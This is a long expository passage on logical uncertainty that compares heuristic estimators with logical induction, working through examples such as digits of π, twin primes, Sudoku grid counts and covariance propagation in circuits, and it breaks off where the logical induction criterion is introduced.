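# Heuristic arguments compared with logical induction and other accounts of logical uncertainty

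## Uncertainty about facts that logic already settles

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement or quantity that logic or computation already fixes but that the reasoner has not worked out. The digits of π are the standard example. The definition of π determines its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit, but nobody has the computing power to find it. Most people would say that the probability of this digit being a 7 is 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, pointed out that this answer is odd because no random process picks the digit, so 1/10 cannot be the chance of anything. He added that mathematicians had not proved that π is normal in base 10, meaning that every string of digits appears in the long run as often as it would in a random sequence, so even the claim that a tenth of the digits are 7s was unproved. Still, 1/10 seems right, and someone who was almost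 sure that the digit was a 9 but could give no reason would seem unreasonable.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows what program the computer runs may still be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and the observer can remove it only by looking at the coin. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, the observer may also be unsure of the output, but this uncertainty is logical and can be removed just by thinking for longer. Logical uncertainty covers anything a reasoner has not yet computed, including facts like this digit that any laptop can find.

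Mathematicians are often uncertain about statements that logic already settles. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N of the whole numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a reasonable first credence that a particular number near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime is about 1/230. Someone who then notices that the number is odd should double that credence to about 1/115, since half the numbers nearby are even and none of those is prime, even though the number was either prime or composite all along. Mathematicians also have credences in conjectures. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang published a bound on the gaps between primes in 2014, they were tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture, and they ask how much they should have raised it.

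The behaviour of a program raises the same question. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One design cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it has only two states, proof found and proof not found. A program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need an intermediate credence about what the opponent's code will do, formed before any proof is available.

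### Sentences, proofs and credences

A formal language is a fixed set of symbols with grammar rules that a machine can check. A sentence is a grammatical string of these symbols that makes a definite claim, such as a symbolic version of "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7". Axioms are the sentences we accept as starting points, and the usual ones for whole numbers are called Peano arithmetic. A proof is a finite series of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and its last sentence is a theorem. Disproving a sentence means proving its negation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved, but a long enough calculation can settle what any given digit of π is.

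A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The expectation of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by the credence that it is the true one. Someone who gives each of the ten digits a credence of 1/10 has an expectation of 4.5 for the unknown digit. A sentence can also be treated as a quantity, with the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so its expectation equals the credence in it. For this reason, some work on logical uncertainty uses probabilities and some uses estimates to study much the same problem.

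Credences are coherent when they agree with the laws of probability. Yuan states those laws for sentences as three conditions, in which P(A) stands for the credence in A:

- a sentence that is true by logic alone has credence 1;
- equivalent sentences have the same credence;
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), for any A and B.

These conditions imply familiar rules of probability. If A is a logical truth, the last condition becomes P(B) + P(not B) = 1. If A implies B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", so P(A) cannot exceed P(B).

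### Why a coherent reasoner learns nothing from a proof

Every theorem of arithmetic follows logically from the axioms, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms must give every theorem credence 1 and every disprovable sentence credence 0. This holds even if nobody has found the proof, or if the proof is too long to fit in the universe. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this idealisation, in which the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

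Of the ten sentences about the digit of π ("the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on), one is a theorem and the axioms refute the other nine. A coherent reasoner therefore gives 1 to the theorem and 0 to the rest. Giving each sentence a credence of 1/10 violates the laws of probability in all ten cases, even though it seems sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues give a shorter argument. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. A coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of a sentence as of anything that implies it, and so must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

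Updating does not help, because discovering a proof changes none of a Bayesian reasoner's credences. When the reasoner learns some evidence E, its new credence in A is P(A and E) divided by P(E). If E is a theorem, then P(E) was already 1 and P(A and E) already equaled P(A), so the new credence equals the old one.

Real mathematical learning looks different, and David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gave an example in a comment on Yuan's article. You have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, your formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. Suppose you had given a 10% probability to the formula being wrong but still passing this test. Your prior credence that it would pass was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and Bayes' rule raises your credence in the formula to 0.5/0.6,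 or about 83%. The arithmetic is ordinary probability, but it works only because you were unsure whether the formula would pass. A line of algebra would have settled that, and coherence forbids uncertainty about such facts.

Coherence allows doubt about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. For instance, a coherent reasoner can be unsure whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. This doesn't help someone who is unsure about a digit, because the axioms already settle its value.

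Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute credences that are coherent and give every theorem of arithmetic credence 1. In outline, their proof supposes that such a program exists and uses it in a procedure that goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. For the first sentence, the procedure calculates the credences in the sentence and its negation more and more precisely until it finds one of the two with credence visibly above 0, and it keeps that one. At least one must have positive credence because the two credences sum to 1. The procedure does the same for each later sentence, now calculating its credence jointly with everything already kept. What has been kept always has positive joint credence, so it never contradicts the axioms, and the procedure eventually decides every sentence of arithmetic. Gödel's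 incompleteness theorem rules out any such procedure. Logical omniscience is therefore out of reach for every computer, however fast, as well as for people, which is a reason for caution about treating it as a harmless ideal that real reasoners approximate, as engineers treat frictionless planes.

One also cannot simply dismiss the laws of probability, because there is a well-known argument for them. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1920s and 1930s that a person with incoherent credences will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. But by this standard it is also irrational not to have finished calculating the digit. If you have a credence of 1/10 that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, you should be glad to pay nine cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. If the digit is not a 7, you lose in every logically possible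 situation, and a bookmaker who has done the calculation can keep selling you tickets. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990, as Garrabrant and colleagues report, that a bookmaker can do this by knowing just one logical fact that you do not.

### Early statements of the problem

The statistician I. J. Good had seen the difficulty by 1950, and proposed a weaker form of coherence that a reasoner with limited time could meet. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through calculation, without new observations. In the separate study of the logic of knowledge, *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces logical omniscience to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka, in which formal knowers know everything that follows from what they know.

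Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, complained that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 article) starts from that remark. The Dutch book argument concerns bettors who lose money "whatever happens", which usually means in every situation that logic permits. Hacking takes it to mean in every situation that the person has not yet ruled out. Until someone calculates the digit, the bettor has not ruled out that it is a 7, and a credence of 1/10 in that possibility exposes them to no loss that they could have foreseen. On this account, a person learns something from a proof because it rules out situations that they had still considered possible.

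This makes room for logical uncertainty but does little to determine what the credences should be. If all ten digits are still on the list, a credence of 1/10 in each passes the test, but so does 0.91 in a 9 and 0.01 in each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues object that Hacking's approach and later ones like it relax the laws of probability until someone finds the proof, but leave open how to assign probabilities in the meantime. Relaxing the laws too much is also a danger. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* describes the task as a balance, where the agent derives no more than its time and memory allow but still derives what one could reasonably expect of it. Mercier and colleagues likewise see little point in credences that ignore all inferential relations between sentences, since one would then hardly need a logical language.

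### Four accounts and where they part

Four research programmes try to say what the credences should be in the meantime, and they differ in their inputs and outputs. Heuristic estimators, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. They treat things as unrelated until an argument connects them. Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced, take a stream of theorems that some slow procedure proves day by day and return a price for every sentence on each day, as in a betting market. Bayesian distributions over sentences take a prior, the credences held before the evidence comes in, and return a posterior, those credences after conditioning on what the reasoner has learned. The fourth programme takes a distribution of problems, such as randomly chosen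 thousand-digit numbers to be sorted into prime and composite, and returns a predictor whose errors no efficient rival can predict. This requirement is close to what computer scientists call multiaccuracy.

These differences reflect a disagreement about what the probability is for. Christiano and colleagues want it to summarize the arguments found so far, so they allow a heuristic estimate to be uncalibrated, meaning that the share of true statements among those it rates at 30% need not be near 30%. Garrabrant and colleagues want a forecast that gives high probabilities to sentences that will eventually be proved, well before the proofs arrive. A fair summary of a few bad arguments would be a poor forecast, and a method that forecasts well may have no arguments to support its probabilities.

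The programmes also disagree about which conditions the probabilities must satisfy. No algorithm can be fully coherent at every moment, so each programme has to choose which laws of probability to keep, and whether to keep them always, approximately or only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements from the literature, most of them plausible on their own, and noted that no method can meet them all.

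The last disagreement is over what would show a probability to be wrong. If someone computed the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, the result would not show that 1/10 was the wrong probability for a 7, whether or not the digit was 7. A critic would have to show instead that 7s were far too common in a long run of comparable digits, that a bettor kept making money at the stated odds, that π had a feature nobody had taken into account, or that a fast method could predict the direction of the errors.

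## Heuristic estimators: best guesses from arguments supplied as input

Heuristic estimation is the closest of the four programmes to what mathematicians already do when they have no proof. To estimate how many primes of a certain kind lie below a billion, for example, they multiply a few probabilities together, look for reasons the result might be wrong, correct for the ones they find, and put some trust in the answer. Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that can follow such an argument and work out what estimate it supports, much as a computer can already check that a proof is valid.

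A heuristic estimator takes an expression Y, which defines a number, and a set Π of arguments about Y, and returns a best guess at the number. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the estimator on a proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof. The verifier accepts the statement if the proof is valid, rejects it if the text is a valid disproof, and otherwise returns a question mark. The paper denotes the estimator's guess by G(Y | Π), to avoid a symbol that looks too much like an ordinary expected value. If Y stands for a statement, G(Y | Π) is a probability.

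The estimator must return a number even when Π is empty, whereas a verifier gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof. One valid proof is enough for a verifier, but later arguments can overturn a heuristic argument, so the estimator has to accept a whole set. If Alice offers a reason to think that a statement is true and Bob offers a reason to think that it is false, G must combine the two. The estimator does not find the arguments itself, so if it receives only poor ones, it will return a poor estimate even when it is working correctly.

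Christiano, Hilton and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of twenty digits. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimals of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Without any arguments, there is no reason to favour any digit, so each has an expectation of 4.5 and G(Y | ∅) should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth decimal of √101 is 5, which only requires checking that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049876, changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Proofs that the next two digits are 4 and 1 bring it to 90 and then 86.5. With all twenty proofs, it is 78, the correct sum. An argument can also change the estimate without determining a digit. A proof that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879 leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 as candidates, with an average of 6.5, and should move the opening estimate from 90 to 92.

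### Twin primes

The digits of different square roots have no obvious connection, so adding up averages works well. Primes require more care, for example when estimating the number of twin prime pairs (x, x + 2), such as 11 and 13, with x up to some large N.

By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and the same goes for the number two places further on. Nobody can calculate the probability that both are prime. Under the presumption of independence, we multiply the two probabilities unless we know of a connection between the events. That gives about 1/ln²N for each pair, and so about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N grows. If we also treat the different pairs as independent of one another, the probability that only finitely many of them are twin primes is 0, so the twin prime conjecture gets probability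 1.

The same two steps can be applied to pairs (x, x + 1). They give an estimate of N/ln²N pairs of consecutive primes, and probability 1 that there are infinitely many. But there is exactly one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The mistake is the presumption of independence, not the calculation, and taking parity into account is enough to overturn the estimate.

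Parity affects the twin primes too, but in the opposite direction. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by the other small primes lowers the estimate a little. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The actual probability is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the estimate needs multiplying by 3/4. The same reasoning gives 15/16 for the prime 5, 35/36 for 7, and p(p − 2)/(p − 1)² for any odd prime p. The product of all these factors is the twin prime constant, C₂ ≈ 0.660. Together with the factor of 2 for parity, it raises the estimate by about 30%, from N/ln²N to 2C₂N/ln²N.

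Terence Tao described both moves in a 2012 blog post that Christiano and colleagues quote. His "basic heuristic" is to treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation. If there is some obvious correlation but no reason to suspect more, his "advanced heuristic" is to treat the events as independent after accounting for whatever causes the obvious correlation. The correction for small primes is an example of the advanced heuristic. Both rules depend on what a mathematician finds obvious or suspects, and an algorithm would have to work without that judgment.

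Number theorists have a partial substitute, the Cramér model, which replaces the primes with a random set containing each whole number x with probability 1/ln x. The model does not give the 30% correction. Christiano and colleagues point out a flaw in one possible repair, which lets an argument prove any property of the primes and then treats the primes as a random set with that property. A suitable choice of property would then support any conclusion.

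The presumption of independence can also give an answer that is wrong by a constant factor, as a case with a known answer shows. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it. Treating divisibility by each prime as independent suggests that the probability that x is prime is the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x. Christiano and colleagues treat this as an equation for the unknown density of the primes, solve it, and get the correct 1/ln x. But Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that the product over the actual primes is close to 0.56/ln x. Both versions make the density proportional to 1/ln x, but whether the heuristic gets the constant right depends on how one sets it up.

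Neither the conjecture nor the more exact count has been proved. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that 2C₂N/ln²N is right in the long run, with no further correction of this size needed. Counts of twin primes seem to agree with it. *The Hardy-Littlewood asymptotic for prime pairs of fixed even difference* (2026) provides the latest theoretical support by deriving such a count, but it assumes another unproved conjecture, about the Riemann zeta function.

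Progress on the twin prime conjecture itself has come from proving that ever smaller gaps between primes occur infinitely often. Zhang's bound was 70 million, and by 2014 others had brought it down to 246. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, reached 240, and within days Weijie Su of OpenAI announced 186, using an internal version of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the conjecture, which needs a gap of 2, was still far away. The obstacle is the parity barrier. Sieve methods, the main tools in this area, struggle to tell numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, writes that getting past this barrier would take information about the primes that is well beyond anyone's reach.

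So a few lines of multiplication give an answer that a century of work has not proved. According to Christiano and colleagues, this is because a heuristic estimate reflects the connections that people have noticed so far, while a proof has to rule out every connection they might have missed.

### What the probabilities leave out

A heuristic estimate can be wrong through chance or through oversight, and the probabilities that come out of the calculation cover only chance.

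The numbers between 10,000 and 10,100 show the role of chance. Each has a probability of roughly 1/100 of starting a twin pair, so we should expect about one pair, though finding none or several would not be very surprising. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. With the 30% correction, the expected number is nearer 1.6, and the probability of four or more is about 7%. This is a little unusual, but not a reason to rethink the distribution of primes.

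A heuristic estimate can leave a question uncertain even if every presumption behind it is sound. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns an input into 256 bits with no visible pattern. Whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros, for example, is already fixed. But if each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs independently has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

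The more serious risk is overlooking a relevant argument. The estimate that gave probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime did not allow for someone later mentioning even numbers. The probability of 1 for the twin prime conjecture also makes no allowance for overlooked arguments. It means that if the known connections are the only important ones, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1. It does not justify staking everything on the conjecture.

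Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2, is a test case with a known answer. For n = 4, Christiano and colleagues estimate how often a number of the form a⁴ + b⁴ should happen to be a fourth power, and get a 2.8% chance of any solution. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution through by a constant gives another solution, so the cases are not independent, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Allowing for where fourth powers cluster, and for their remainders when divided by 5, raises it to 2.2%. None of these arguments changes the estimate much, and checking more small cases soon makes a solution look very unlikely.

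For n = 3, the same method predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many solutions, but they are rare, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which had a probability of about 5% under the method. The reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise this way from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a peculiarity of cubes. They compare it with the equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions, but the heuristic predicts infinitely many rare ones. The heuristic was right, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

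It is hard to judge from a few famous examples how often such arguments succeed. The same paper attempts a broader survey by sampling at random from Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. Its three authors judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments with no formal standard. The figure also shows only that such arguments are easy to find, since nobody yet knows whether the unsolved conjectures are true.

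### Six conditions on an estimator

An estimator is easy to build if its estimates don't have to be consistent with each other. Let every argument be a proof that Y lies between two bounds, and let G return the midpoint of the tightest bounds so far. Suppose that A and B are each either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) lie between 0 and 1, so G gives each of them 1/2. Exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum is 1, but the estimates add up to 2. A sensible estimator would give each product 1/4.

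To exclude estimators like this one, Christiano and colleagues list six conditions:

- Constants: if Y is simply a number c, then G(c | Π) = c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π), for any numbers a and b.
- Respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π, and G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.
- Irrelevant arguments: adding an argument that has no bearing on Y leaves G(Y | Π) unchanged.
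- Repetition and order: repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- Presumption of independence: if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant to Y or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. The other four are precise once someone has chosen a proof system. An estimator's usefulness depends mostly on the two informal conditions. If it applied the presumption of independence too freely, it would again predict infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, and if it dropped the presumption at any hint of a connection, it would add little to what proofs already provide.

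The listed properties are much weaker than full coherence. G(2 | Π) must be 2, but G(2 × 2 | Π) need not be 4 until Π includes an argument showing the multiplication. Likewise, linearity and respect for proofs together require G to give two provably equal quantities the same estimate, but only after the proof has been added to Π. An estimator has to respect only the proofs in Π, which a computer could in principle do, whereas logical omniscience would require agreement with every proof that exists.

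A valid argument can move the estimate further from the truth, so the six conditions don't require every valid argument to improve it. In the digit sum example, the first proof was correct, but it moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5 when the answer was 78. In 2022, no known estimator satisfied all six conditions. In 2024, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues added another, iterated estimation, under which an estimator cannot predict which way new arguments will move its estimate.

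### Counting Sudoku grids

A Sudoku grid is a 9 × 9 square of digits in which every row, every column and each of the nine 3 × 3 blocks contains each digit from 1 to 9. The number of such grids is fixed and very large. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates this number twice, in an example he credits to Xu.

There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the square with digits. A random row contains every digit with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 1 in 1,070, and the same is true of a column or a block. Treating all 27 constraints as independent gives

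9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵,

which is much less than one grid, so any newspaper refutes it.

Wu's second attempt begins with the (9!)⁹ squares in which all nine blocks are correct. Correct blocks make repeated digits in a row less common, so a given row is now right with probability about 1 in 353. Treating the nine rows and nine columns as independent gives about 15,000 grids.

The estimate of 15,000 is still far too low. Relabelling the digits of a valid grid, for instance by changing every 1 into a 2 and every 2 into a 1, gives another valid grid. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to relabel the digits, so there are at least that many valid grids. An estimator that respects proofs would have to raise its estimate after receiving this argument, though the argument alone doesn't determine the new estimate.

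Wu attributes the shortfall to neglected correlations among the row and column constraints. Nearly all of it comes from rows affecting other rows and columns affecting other columns. If the blocks are correct, a band of three side-by-side blocks contains each digit three times, so once two of its three rows are right, the third must be right as well. The second estimate nevertheless applied a 353-fold reduction for the third row in each of the three bands, and did the same for the third column in each of the three vertical stacks of blocks.

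We can avoid the mistake by counting the bands exactly. The first block in a band can be filled in 9! ways. There are then 56 ways to share out the digits among the rows of the other two blocks, and 3! = 6 ways to order each of the six strips of three cells. So the number of ways to fill a band is

N = 9! × 56 × 6⁶ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹¹.

Three bands make a full square, so N³ squares have every block and every row right. By symmetry, N³ squares have every block and every column right. The only thing left to presume is that, among the (9!)⁹ squares with correct blocks, having all the rows right is independent of having all the columns right. The estimate is then

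(9!)⁹ × (N³/(9!)⁹)² = N⁶/(9!)⁹ ≈ 6.66 × 10²¹.

Wu gives the true number as about 7 × 10²¹. To three figures it is 6.67 × 10²¹, and the estimate is within about 0.2% of that.

The three attempts use the same presumption, but after different amounts of exact counting. We can't tell from the presumption alone that the last attempt is off by 0.2% and the second by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. A person can see that the band argument accounts for everything in the block argument and more. A formal estimator given both would have to reach the same conclusion by rule, without looking up the answer.

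### Following estimates through a circuit

Christiano and colleagues come closest to an actual estimator in the simplified setting of arithmetic circuits. An arithmetic circuit is a calculation written as a list of steps, each of which is an input, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier steps. The inputs are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average output from the steps, without running the calculation on sample inputs.

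Mean propagation, the crudest method, goes through the steps in order and estimates a mean μ for each. The mean of a constant is the constant, and the mean of an input is 0. For the sum of steps a and b, the method uses μ_a + μ_b, which is always correct if μ_a and μ_b are. For their product, it uses μ_a × μ_b, by the presumption of independence.

Mean propagation gives the wrong mean for the circuit that calculates (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) from two inputs. The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0. This misses that the two factors share z₂ and tend to rise and fall together. The product expands to z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂². The first three terms average 0 and the last averages 1, so the true mean is 1.

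Covariance propagation accounts for this. The covariance of two quantities is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is the error in estimating E[XY] under the presumption of independence. The method now tracks each step's mean, its variance, and its covariance with every earlier step. If σ_jk is the covariance of steps j and k, and σ_kk is the variance of step k, the rules for a new step k are as follows.

If k is the sum of a and b:

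- μ_k = μ_a + μ_b
- σ_jk = σ_ja + σ_jb
- σ_kk = σ_aa + 2σ_ab + σ_bb

If k is the product of a and b:

- μ_k = μ_a μ_b + σ_ab
- σ_jk = σ_ja μ_b + σ_jb μ_a
- σ_kk = σ_ab² + 2σ_ab μ_a μ_b + σ_aa σ_bb + σ_aa μ_b² + σ_bb μ_a²

An input starts with variance 1 and zero covariance with anything before it. Constants have zero variance and zero covariance with everything. In the example, the factors z₁ + z₂ and 1 + z₂ have covariance 1 because both contain z₂, so the estimate of their product becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

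The rules for sums and the rule for the mean of a product are exact, as long as the earlier figures are right. The two remaining rules need a new default assumption, because the covariance of a product with a third quantity depends on how all three vary together. Christiano and colleagues assume that the quantities are jointly normal. Their main justification is that the joint normal distribution has the greatest entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, which means roughly that it assumes the least additional information.

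The default soon gives wrong estimates. Suppose a circuit squares a standard normal input z, squares the result to get z⁴, and multiplies z⁴ by z² to get z⁶. Covariance propagation correctly gives z² a mean of 1 and z⁴ a mean of 3, but it gives z⁶ a mean of 7 when the true mean is 15. The estimate is too low because the method omits a three-way interaction, which is nonzero because z² is not normally distributed.

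Cumulants provide a way to put such interactions back. The joint cumulant κ of a group of quantities measures the part of their interaction that does not come from smaller groups within it. For a single quantity it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three it is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Independent quantities have a joint cumulant of 0, which suggests broadening the presumption of independence to set any cumulant to 0 until someone gives a reason to calculate it. Mean propagation sets cumulants of two or more quantities to 0, and covariance propagation sets those of three or more to 0. Cumulant propagation can keep cumulants of up to any chosen number of quantities. In the last example, keeping those of up to four is enough to get exactly 15.

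A large circuit has too many groups of steps to track them all, so an argument can be a list of the groups worth tracking. The estimator pools the lists in Π, calculates the cumulants for the listed groups, and sets all other cumulants to 0. Repeating or reordering the lists doesn't change the estimate. A good list can capture the important connections with a small fraction of the computation needed to track every group.

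Christiano and colleagues judge that cumulant propagation meets all their conditions except respect for proofs, because it sometimes gives a negative estimate for the square of a real number. They say tracking more cumulants improves estimates in practice but report no experiments. The method was useful but inadequate even in this restricted setting, and they made repairing it their research priority.

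### The problem since 2022

The larger goal was an estimator that accepts the good heuristic arguments mathematicians already make and resists the bad ones. To test for this, Christiano and colleagues take a quantity such as the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, an informal argument about it, and the estimate the argument supports. A candidate G passes if someone can write the argument in its formal language so that G returns roughly that estimate, and keeps returning it whatever further arguments anyone adds. The second condition is meant to catch spurious arguments. Number theorists would be astonished by a large change to the estimated twin-prime count, so if an added argument produces one, G is probably at fault.

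An estimator with the answers built in could pass any fixed set of test cases, so they planned to keep a private set. They also thought that any fully precise estimator then available would accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

Over the next two years, researchers proposed more conditions but did not produce such an estimator. In October 2024 Christiano, Hilton and colleagues still described G as a hypothetical algorithm. They proposed new ways to state that its errors should be unpredictable, and tried one on the average product of normal variables. They proved that finding a linear estimator that meets this condition exactly is computationally intractable, under the usual assumptions about hard counting problems, and conjectured that the same holds for estimators of any kind. In March 2025 Wu wrote that heuristic reasoning still lacked a suitable formal definition, and defined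 deductive estimation only informally, as reasoning from the structure of an expression. His own estimators are narrower than G and are designed for neural networks. They track a simplified description of the network's internal values from one layer to the next, much as covariance propagation does in a circuit.

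## Logical inductors: credences no efficient trader can exploit

In their 2016 work on logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues stated a single condition on credences and proved that an algorithm they described meets it. Nobody has yet built a heuristic estimator that meets every condition proposed for one. The logical induction algorithm takes a growing list of theorems as input, while a heuristic estimator takes a set of arguments.

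The condition weakens the Dutch book standard to answer Eells's objection that a bookmaker who knows one extra logical fact can win. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bookmakers whose bets a computer can work out efficiently, and they allow even these to win some money. The condition rules out only those who can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen requirements. They designed their algorithm to meet just two, computability and resistance to such bookmakers, and proved that ten others follow.

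### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. They formalize this as a deductive process, a computable procedure that gives a finite set of sentences D_n for each day n. Each day's set contains everything in the previous day's set. In their standard example, D_n consists of every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The days only number the steps, and the calculations for one day may take any amount of time.

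Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. Let P_n(A) be the price of sentence A on day n. A share in A is worth a dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false. A price of 0.75 means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares in A at 75 cents and has a credence of 75% in A. The series of daily prices is called a market. Each day's prices reflect what the reasoner has worked out so far, which may be much less than what follows from it.

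A trader is an algorithm that bets against these prices. For each day n, it produces a rule that turns the prices through day n into orders to buy and sell shares. A trader is efficient if it produces this rule in time polynomial in n, for example in at most n² or 10n³ steps, so it can calculate for longer each day.

On one day, a trader might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on the share it sold, so its holdings are worth $3 and it gains 53 cents. If the conjecture is false, its holdings are worth $4 and it gains $1.53.

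A trader can also profit without any information about whether a sentence is true. For example, it can buy the cheaper of A and "not not A" and sell the more expensive one. If the price gap lasts, the trader makes money whether or not A is true.

The only restriction on the orders is that they must vary continuously with the prices. Without it, a trader could exploit sentences about the market itself. For example, it could profit at every price by buying the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and selling it at any other price. At 49 cents the sentence is true, so the trader buys something worth a dollar for 49 cents. At 50 cents the sentence is false, so the trader sells a worthless share for 50 cents. A trader whose orders vary continuously cannot jump from buying to selling, so at some price in between it orders nothing, and the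 reasoner can choose that price.

Garrabrant and colleagues use plausible worlds to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. A plausible world may still contradict arithmetic in a way that the deductive process has not yet exposed. As in Hacking's account, the relevant possibilities are those that nobody has ruled out yet.

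Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5. At first there may be a plausible world where A and B are both false and the trader has lost everything. Once the deductive process lists the theorem "A or B", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead, even if neither A nor B has a proof.

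### The criterion

A trader exploits a market if its plausible net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit. More exactly, let T_i be the trade it makes on day i, including the cash paid or received, and let W(T₁ + … + T_n) be the total value in world W of its trades through day n. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world W plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above.

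For example, suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and its shares are worthless in some plausible world, so its lowest net worth is −$4.50. From day 10 onwards, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth on day n is n/2 dollars, which grows without limit.

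The logical induction criterion is as follows:

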